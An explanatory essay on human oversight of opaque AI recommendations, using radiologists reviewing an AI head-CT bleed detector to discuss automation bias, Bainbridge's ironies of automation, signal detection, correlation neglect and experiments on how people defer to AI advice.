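# Human Oversight of AI Decisions That People Cannot Understand

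## What a person reviewing an AI recommendation is asked to do

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system and step in before it causes harm. Much of this work consists of reviewing the system's recommendations, which are proposed answers that take effect only if someone approves them. The reviewer accepts, changes or rejects each one. Doctors do this with diagnoses and recruiters with job applicants. European Union law requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses.

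Many of these systems are opaque, meaning the reviewer cannot follow how they get from input to output, either because the developer keeps the process hidden or because it is too complex. The reviewer then has to approve or refuse a conclusion without being able to check the reasoning. Psychologists and engineers were already writing about this problem in the early 1980s, when the machines ran chemical plants and flew aircraft.

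### A head scan

A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall, and a doctor orders a CT scan of the head, a stack of X-ray slices through the skull and brain. The urgent question is whether there is bleeding inside the skull. A radiologist reads the scan with the help of an AI tool, but still signs the report. Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool, qER, with British clinicians in *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*. If qER detects a bleed, a fracture or another of its target abnormalities, it displays a summary list, followed by the slices with the suspect areas highlighted. If it detects none, it displays a notice saying so.

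Hospitals have good reasons to want such a tool. British doctors request more than a million head CTs a year, and emergency staff often have to wait for the radiologist's report before treating patients or sending them home. In a study of 375 emergency patients, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, the AI result took an average of 12 minutes, compared with 71 minutes for the radiologist's.

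The tool's recommendation, "haemorrhage, here", is opaque because the tool highlights a place on the scan without giving a reason. The developers trained a neural network on 300,000 scans, and nobody wrote a rule for telling blood from a harmless fleck of calcium, so the radiologist has no rule to look up and dispute.

The radiologist can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, so that a healthy patient gets treatment for a bleed, or a bleeding patient goes home because the tool found nothing. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to favour the machine's output and discount evidence against it, makes over-reliance more likely. A radiologist who skims the slices after seeing the "nothing detected" notice is showing automation bias.

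Studies of head scans have found signs of both errors. Novak and colleagues had 30 radiologists, emergency clinicians and radiographers read 150 scans unaided, and again with qER after a two-week gap. Their sensitivity, the share of abnormal scans they caught, rose from 82.8% to 89.7%. Their specificity, the share of scans without a critical abnormality that they correctly passed, fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. This pattern is consistent with readers accepting some of the tool's false alarms along with its true ones, but practice may explain part of the change because every reader did the unaided round first. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 participants, from radiologists to medical trainees, judge 50 head scans with and without AI advice. Rejecting correct advice hurt their performance more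 than accepting wrong advice did.

Radiologists who use these tools every day report considerable distrust of them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian surveyed 65 radiologists who used a different bleed detector in an American network that reads scans remotely. About half trusted the output when it agreed with their own reading, but only 3.1% trusted it when it conflicted. If reviewers believe a tool only when it agrees with them, it can do little to correct their mistakes beyond prompting a second look. But the distrust may have been sensible, since rejecting a flag is under-reliance only when the flag is right, and only 18.5% of the radiologists thought the tool's false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

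### Observing, interpreting, deciding, acting

A recommender takes over some parts of a decision and leaves others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, named four kinds of function that a designer can automate, each to its own degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, apply a similar scheme, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, to AI recommenders. For the head scan it comes out like this:

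| Stage | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with a recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observing | Goes through the slices and notices a bright patch | The tool processes the slices |
| Interpreting | Considers whether the patch is blood, calcium or an artefact of the scanner | The tool classifies the patch as blood |
| Deciding | Concludes that there is a bleed | The tool proposes that conclusion, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it |
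| Acting | Writes the report and alerts the team | The radiologist does the same |

Srivastava and Feigh describe the human who remains in the process as a "safety checkpoint". They connect over-reliance to the reviewer having to judge a conclusion without having gone through the stage at which people normally form a judgement. They argue that an explanation of the output does not restore that stage, because it comes after the conclusion and the reviewer has to work backwards from that conclusion.

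The reviewer lacks a mental picture of the case, which takes time to build. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial control room operators who ran a plant by hand and came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They then had in mind the results of predictions and decisions they had already made about the plant, more than the raw readings. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such picture and must act on minimal information.

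The head scan is a mild case of the problem because the slices are still on the screen, and a radiologist with enough time can go through them without the tool. A reviewer who receives only a risk score has no source material to check it against. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) argues that recommenders presented like this, as black boxes without context, can lead people to rely on them too much or too little and to understand the situation less well. It proposes showing reviewers the task context, meaning information about the situation itself.

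### Bainbridge's impossible task

Even a reviewer who has the time and the data might be unable to check the machine, for a reason given by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working.

Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The operator first needs to know what correct behaviour would look like, which takes special training or special displays. Even then, if the rules for the decisions can be fully specified, a computer will apply them faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following them. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because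 human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking the computer, and when the two disagree there is no way to tell which to accept.

Bainbridge also recognized that detailed checking requires the computer to use methods and criteria, and work at a speed, that the operator can follow, even where other methods work better. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement begins, and an opaque system by definition uses methods the operator cannot follow.

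*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three domains and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable, but the same ironies remained. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite some areas of medical diagnostics as a typical modern example, where the people whose imperfections the AI was supposed to overcome end up overseeing it.

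In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, imagines a medical AI called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If the question is yes-or-no, such as whether there is a bleed, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of DocBot's, the two will disagree in 26 of 100 cases. DocBot will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8. Overriding DocBot at every disagreement gives 80 correct decisions, and never overriding it gives 90. To do better than 90, the doctor has to be right in more than half of the cases they override, even though they are right in less than a third of all disagreements. A doctor who overrode DocBot in only the 8 cases where the doctor was right would reach 98, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which cases those are.

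But "impossible" is too strong when the reviewer has information that the machine lacks. Novak and colleagues excluded scans that showed earlier brain surgery, shunts, clips or metal, because these features are known to cause wrong outputs from qER. A radiologist who learns from medical notes that a patient had brain surgery last year has a reason to doubt the flag on this scan, even if the radiologist is not generally better than the tool at reading scans. Bainbridge's argument is strongest when the person and the machine have the same information and the machine uses it better.

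### What would count as success

How much this matters depends on what the reviewer is there to achieve. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from a seminar of psychologists, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as something people do deliberately to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. On this definition, the radiologist's signature is valuable only if it changes what happens to patients.

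Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness. The least demanding is handover, where the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. This is easiest when the failure is obvious. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, recorded that a bleed detector returned an error instead of a result on 3,383 of 61,704 scans. When this happens, the radiologist reads the scan without the AI.

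When an AI tool produces a wrong result that looks normal, the reviewer must notice the error and decide whether to override the result. Whether this works depends on how detectable the error is, how well the reviewer can spot it, and whether the available intervention is effective.

The highest level is synergy, in which the reviewer overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. In the DocBot example, that means anything above 90. Synergy includes a risk that the lower levels leave out, which is that reviewers can do harm by overruling a machine that was right. Bainbridge's impossible task is a problem for error detection and synergy, but much less of a problem for handover, provided the reviewer can still do the job unaided.

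The radiologist does not have to do all of this alone. Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles, and the same radiologist can fill both by using the tool to read a scan and correcting it in real time. A senior colleague may also audit diagnoses, or a clinical safety officer may watch for a decline in the tool's performance over many patients. These people work with aggregate results and do not have to follow the tool's reasoning on any one scan. Their findings protect later patients but usually come too late to help the patient being scanned.

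### The condition that opacity removes

Sterz and colleagues ask what has to be true of the person. Their answer is that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The radiologist can strike the word "haemorrhage" from the report. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores.
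- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation they are deciding in, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them.
- Self-control: they can choose any of the actions open to them and follow through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. A radiologist who approves everything in order to finish early fails here.

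Opacity takes away epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues map the features of a job to the conditions they affect, and they link the system's understandability only to epistemic access. The radiologist may have full authority over the report, be well rested and want to protect the patient, and still be unable to tell whether a particular flag is wrong. More authority or diligence will not directly make up for this lack of access, though a diligent reviewer may find out more.

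Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together are what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a reviewer without epistemic access is not responsible in that sense for the errors they let through, even if the hospital's paperwork assigns them responsibility. Opacity may also weaken reviewers' intentions indirectly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers may let a bad output stand if they expect to have to justify an override and think they have no good justification. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 32.3% of the radiologists said they felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI.

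A reviewer who doesn't understand the algorithm can still have some epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues define as knowledge of the decision situation, of which the algorithm is only one part. They require only enough knowledge to achieve the aim. A radiologist might know enough from the patient's history and the kinds of scan on which the tool tends to fail, even without knowing how the network weighs pixels. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much knowledge is enough in a given setting.

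## When deferring to an AI is rational

A reviewer defers to an AI when they adopt its answer in place of their own. The deference is blind if they have not weighed any evidence about the particular case. Even blind deference can be rational. If the AI is right more often than the reviewer, and the reviewer has no other information about which of them is right, always following the AI produces more correct decisions than any other policy.

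### Overriding the AI on 1,000 scans

In the DocBot example scaled up to 1,000 head scans, the AI reads 900 correctly and the radiologist 800. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 260 scans, of which the AI is right on 180 and the radiologist on 80. Both are wrong on another 20, where no rule for choosing between their answers can give the correct one.

A radiologist who knows only these totals should never override, and so catches none of the AI's 100 errors.

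Now suppose that 150 of the scans are blurred because the patient moved. The AI reads only half of the blurred scans correctly, while the radiologist reads 80% of them correctly. That means the AI gets 75 of the blurred scans right and 825 of the 850 clear ones. If the radiologist overrides the AI on blurred scans and defers to it on clear ones, 120 plus 825, or 945, scans are read correctly. The radiologist has corrected 60 of the AI's errors and added 15 of their own.

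The radiologist now knows something about the AI's error boundary, the set of conditions under which it tends to be wrong, but is no better at reading scans than before. When errors are independent and equally serious, overriding the AI improves results on any recognisable group of cases where the reviewer is more accurate, even if the AI is far better on average. Information that the AI has not seen, like a note about earlier brain surgery, can also justify overriding the AI for a single patient.

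The AI can supply some of this information itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can help a person more than a more accurate one, if its confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, suppose an AI reads only 870 scans correctly, but marks 220 as doubtful and is right on half of those. If the radiologist takes over the doubtful scans and still reads 80% of them correctly, the total number of correct readings rises to 936. With the more accurate AI, the total stays at 900 if the AI gives no sign of doubt and the radiologist knows nothing about the blur.

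All of this assumes that a missed bleed and a false alarm are equally bad, but a hospital would not treat them that way. Suppose half the scans contain a bleed, and the radiologist and the AI are each as accurate on scans with a bleed as on scans without one. A radiologist who sees a bleed where the AI detects none then has a 31% chance of being right. If missing a bleed is more than 2.25 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the radiologist should report the bleed, even without knowing where the AI fails.

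### Errors that the reviewer shares

Independence is a generous assumption, since a scan that is hard for the AI is often hard for people too. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula for the share of cases on which both are wrong, where *e*<sub>H</sub> and *e*<sub>A</sub> are the error rates of the human and the AI and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

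P(both wrong) = *e*<sub>H</sub>*e*<sub>A</sub> + ρ√[*e*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>H</sub>) *e*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>A</sub>)]

If the radiologist has an error rate of 0.2, the AI has an error rate of 0.1, and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 20 of the 1,000 scans. With a correlation of 0.25, both are wrong on 50. The radiologist could then catch at most 50 of the AI's errors instead of 80, so even perfect judgement about when to override would give 950 correct readings instead of 980. At a correlation of two-thirds, the highest these error rates allow, the radiologist misreads every scan that the AI misreads.

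The figure of 945 depends directly on how well the radiologist reads blurred scans, not on this correlation, and blur may well affect people too. If the radiologist's accuracy on those scans drops to 60%, the same policy gives 915, and at 50% it gives 900, which is no better than always deferring. Knowing where the AI is weak therefore helps only if the reviewer is more accurate there.

Combining people and machines can work very well when they make different kinds of errors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and AI systems made systematically different errors that cancelled out.

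### Rejecting more is not detecting better

If a hospital worries about over-reliance and tells its radiologists to be more sceptical of the AI, this can backfire. The reason depends on the difference between two things that affect how often a reviewer rejects the AI's output. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a fault they need before they reject an output. The terms come from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to oversight.

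Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *F* the share of right outputs that they reject. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84. Then:

Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

In the model behind the formulas, every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, and wrong outputs arouse more on average than correct ones. *d′* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. *c* is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to reject, measured from the midpoint between the averages, so a reviewer with a high *c* rarely rejects an output.

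Here are four ways of reviewing the same 1,000 scans, where a rejection always means switching to the opposite answer:

| Policy | AI errors caught (of 100) | Right outputs rejected (of 900) | Total correct | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 900 | – | – |
| Override at every disagreement | 80 | 180 | 800 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Same sensitivity, more suspicious | 90 | 310 | 680 | 1.68 | −0.44 |
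| Override only on blurred scans | 60 | 15 | 945 | 2.38 | 0.94 |

The more suspicious reviewer catches the most errors but has by far the worst total. Someone who audited only the AI's mistakes would rank this reviewer first. The reviewer who knows about the blur catches fewer errors than the other two reviewers who override the AI, but rejects very few correct outputs.

Benk and Miller (2026) show in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that an interface can move the criterion without improving sensitivity. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, and gave some participants recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The criterion here was how much evidence people needed before saying the theme was present, so it concerned the puzzle and not the AI. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with them. Neither accuracy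 nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as people with no AI. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection to predict how accurate a person with an AI adviser will be. They assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees, so the AI's effect depends on what people do when it disagrees. Across ten datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopy and deepfakes, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. A radiologist who switched at these rates on the 1,000 scans would be correct on the 720 where both are right, on 64 of the 80 where only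 the radiologist is right, and on 61 of the 180 where only the AI is right. The total is 845, compared with 800 for the radiologist alone and 900 for the AI alone.

### What experiments on human–AI teams found

Experiments show the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

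The average hid a difference between cases where the AI was better alone and cases where the human was. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). When the human was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example of two tasks on which the AI was 73% accurate. People classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. The researchers hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would be a problem for oversight, because organisations have most reason to install an AI where it outperforms their staff.

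Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Teams came closer to beating both the human alone and the AI alone when they divided the work, for instance into separate sub-tasks, but this comparison was exploratory and does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

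These averages are a reason to doubt that adding a reviewer improves accuracy by default, but they are weak evidence about any particular job because results varied greatly between experiments.

### Counting the same evidence twice

So far the radiologist has either kept their own answer or taken the AI's. In practice, people often treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence and adjust their confidence. This leads to errors if the AI is relying on evidence they have already considered, because they count it twice.

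Suppose one scan in ten shows a bleed, and a bright fleck is nine times as likely to appear on a scan with a bleed as on one without. A radiologist who sees the fleck should put the probability of a bleed at 50%. If the AI then flags the scan based only on the same fleck, the flag adds no new evidence and the probability is still 50%. But a radiologist who treats the flag as separate evidence of equal strength will arrive at 90%. This mistake of treating the AI's advice as independent when it isn't is called correlation neglect.

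When a person and an AI agree on the basis of independent evidence, a large jump in confidence is correct. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, but independent flags from both mean an 83.1% chance.

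Amin and colleagues' model covers everything between these extremes. The human and the AI each have some of a pool of clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The human estimates the quantity, and the estimate is scored by its squared error. They show that the benefit of giving the human the AI's output is the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for misusing the output. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would incur no penalty, so they could never do worse for having seen the output.

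People who neglect correlation can do worse. Their results depend on the overlap and precision of the evidence. Precision is the inverse of variance and measures how tightly the evidence constrains the answer. τ<sub>H</sub> is the precision of the human's clues, τ<sub>A</sub> is that of the AI's, and τ<sub>0</sub> is that of the background knowledge available before either looks at the case.

- If λ is below ½, the AI always helps the human, however weak it is.
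- If λ is above ½, a weak AI makes the human worse. It helps only once τ<sub>A</sub> exceeds (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)(2λ − 1).
- If λ is above ½ + τ<sub>H</sub>/[2(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)], the human with AI never beats both the human alone and the AI alone. The more precise of the two should simply decide.

For example, suppose τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> are both 1 and the human already has two-thirds of the AI's clues. An AI with a precision below 0.67 then does harm. Between 0.67 and about 1.11, the combination of human and AI is best, and above that the AI should decide alone. The range in which the combination is best is narrow, and it disappears when the overlap reaches three-quarters.

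Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people keep making this mistake. This conclusion relies on the overlap staying constant, which follows from their assumption that a better AI draws more clues at random from the same pool. They acknowledge that the overlap can change if people redirect their attention. In the model, a radiologist who spends a spare minute reading the patient's notes, which the AI never receives, has more to add than one who spends it looking for the fleck the AI has already found. They report no measurement of λ for head scans, but they cite an experiment in which radiologists combined AI predictions with their own information so poorly that some diagnoses got worse.

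### Should the AI's view replace the reviewer's reasons?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about human experts. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) reviews the debate, much of which concerns Linda Zagzebski's preemption thesis. It holds that when an authority believes something, that fact should replace your own reasons for or against it, rather than be added to them. The main argument, which goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that if the authority is right more often than you are, following it every time makes you as accurate as it is, and mixing in your own judgement makes you less accurate. This argument supports never overriding the AI when the odds are 180 to 80.

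One objection is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a route at 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and got into the plane without explaining. Bocheński followed. The instructor was probably right, but may never have considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

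Defenders of preemption answer that an expert will usually have considered your reasons already, so weighing them again would count them twice. This is the same worry as correlation neglect, and the clue model suggests how to resolve it. Preemption is correct if the AI has every clue that the reviewer has, because a perfect reasoner would then give the reviewer's own view no further weight. But it loses information if the reviewer has a clue that the AI lacks.

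Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that preemption, in which a person replaces their own reasons with an authority's verdict, is even less suitable for AI than for human experts. Users may assume that an accurate system has already taken their reasons into account. An AI also doesn't show the hesitation or slips in logic that help people recognize a bad human authority. Finally, a doctor who defers to an opaque verdict gives up their own reasoning and gets none in return.

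Lange proposes a total-evidence account, in which the AI's output is a weighty reason that the user considers along with their others. In practice, the user defers by default but withholds or revisits that deference if any of these conditions holds:

- The question is outside the domain in which the AI has been validated.
- There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or makes recurring errors.
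- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This does better than blanket preemption on the 1,000 scans. The AI's errors on blurred scans recur, so the radiologist stops deferring on those scans and the total rises from 900 to 945. But a defender of preemption could get the same result by saying that authority is always relative to a domain and that the AI is not an authority on blurred scans. On the clear scans, Lange's user defers, as preemption recommends. The two views are therefore closer in practice than the dispute suggests.

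The conditions also need numbers, which Lange doesn't give. On the clear scans, the radiologist and the AI disagree 185 times, and the radiologist is right in only 20 of those cases. Overriding the AI in such a case is more likely to be right than wrong only if the radiologist has new evidence that is more than eight times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. "The AI plausibly did not consider this" is a much weaker condition, and a radiologist who overrode the AI whenever it was met could easily end up below 900.

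The condition about other authorities is too strict if it applies to each colleague separately. A second radiologist who is right 80% of the time is not comparably reliable to an AI that is right 90% of the time. But when both radiologists independently disagree with the AI, they are right 64% of the time. Letting the second radiologist settle every disagreement would give 928 correct readings, even if nobody knew about the blur. Berger and colleagues simulated this arrangement with real judgements, and in all ten datasets it beat showing people the AI's advice.

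Lange is right about the ideal case, since someone who weighs evidence perfectly can't do worse by considering all of it. Preemption is more convincing as a policy for people who weigh evidence imperfectly. The radiologist who got 845 by using their own judgement would have got 900 by always deferring to the AI. For most reviewers, a sensible compromise is probably to defer by default and override only in a short list of recognisable situations where someone has checked that overriding improves the results.

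### Proofs checked by computer

In mathematics, a reviewer can sometimes accept an AI's result without following its reasoning or relying on its track record. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Mathematicians don't have to retrace the agents' work, because a computer has checked the proof.

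To use a proof checker such as Lean, someone first writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language. The AI then supplies a proof in that language. A relatively small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. People who rely on the result have to trust the kernel but not the AI. Checking a formal proof takes no judgement about whether its conclusion seems acceptable, so it avoids Bainbridge's impossible task, but no equivalent check exists for head scans.

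The kernel does not check whether the formal theorem is the one people had in mind. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a theorem that involves subtraction may not mean what it appears to mean. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other can be proved whatever its conclusion. Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. For the Navier–Stokes result, that reader has to notice the outside force, because a proof that fluids blow up with such a force does not show that they would do so without it.

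## How reviewers come to accept wrong recommendations

Few recommendations come with a proof that a computer can check, so people have to check most of them. Reviewers who accept everything have rarely decided to do so. For example, a radiologist opens a scan and sees the AI's highlighted patch before forming any view of the slices. They then ask whether the patch could be blood, which is a narrower question than what the scan shows. The tool was right about the last forty scans, and agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing would mean going through every slice and justifying the override.

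Experiments have tested each part of this explanation. They clearly show that people adopt wrong answers from an AI, but the evidence about why is patchier, and some reviewers more often make the opposite error of rejecting correct answers.

### Answering without a view of one's own

A reviewer who has not formed a judgement of a case can still admit it, for instance by asking a colleague for a second opinion. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong.

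In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask an AI declined 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared on screen without being requested, as it does for many reviewers, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. One experiment also measured confidence, which rose from an average of 29.6 to 75.9 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

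Financial incentives helped a little. When participants in the last experiment gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those who saw AI advice declined to answer 7% of the questions, compared with 39% for those who did not see it.

Participants had little reason to expect an AI to fail at film trivia, so they were not foolish to believe it. But many of them would have admitted they didn't know if they had not been shown an answer, and almost none did after seeing one. This fits Srivastava and Feigh's account of over-reliance, in which the reviewer skips the stage where people normally form a judgement. The support is indirect because the experiments recorded participants' answers and confidence but not their thinking.

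### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem.

In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants each attempted seven reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

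| Experiment and condition | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Followed the AI when it was right | Correct without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 79.8% | 92.7% | 45.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 74.6% | 80.3% | 46.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% | 67.4% | 32.6% |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 80.0% | 87.6% | 42.4% |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 57.7% | 92.2% | 64.2% |

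The two columns on following the AI include only the puzzles on which participants chose to consult it, about half of the total. Across all three experiments, when participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Including the puzzles on which people never opened the chat lowers the 79.8% in the first experiment to about 42%.

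These figures overstate the AI's influence. The AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, so some participants would have given it without help. People who were stuck may also have been more likely to open the chat. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm, because the researchers randomly assigned who had access to the AI and when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the AI, including those who didn't consult it, solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to a wrong AI therefore lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, and access to a right one raised it by 25. Since the AI was wrong about half the time, people with access did slightly better overall than people without it.

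Participants were also more confident with the AI, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% without it. Their confidence with the AI was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to follow a wrong AI. It mostly made those who rejected the AI's wrong answer less likely to find the right one. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected the wrong answer and found the right one on 6.2% of the puzzles where they had consulted a wrong AI, about 12 percentage points less than people without a time limit.

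In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that surrender can be reduced, and these participants did follow wrong answers less often. But incentives and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Without them, accuracy fell from 42.4% unaided to 30.7% with a wrong AI, a drop of about 12 points. With them, it fell from 64.2% to 45.5%, about 19 points. The unaided figures rest on one puzzle per person, so the larger drop may be noise, but there is no sign that a wrong AI reduced accuracy any less. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and such quick feedback is often unavailable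 in practice. A radiologist, for example, rarely learns within seconds whether a reading was right.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

### Anchoring on the AI's estimate

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have seen. Pathologists are harder to sway than people paid a few dollars to solve puzzles, but they still anchor on an AI's estimate.

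*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

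The AI's advice improved the experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells on average. The researchers also checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on, because one common method of DNA sequencing needs at least that share. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side when working alone followed the AI to the wrong one. The share of correct judgements that wrong advice overturned must be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include some that the experts got wrong alone. In another 29 assessments, the AI's advice corrected an expert's mistake. The advice therefore caused slightly more errors about the threshold than it corrected.

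Some of the 38 may have crossed the threshold even without the AI's advice, because pathologists vary a lot on this task. No group repeated the task without advice, so it isn't clear how many would have.

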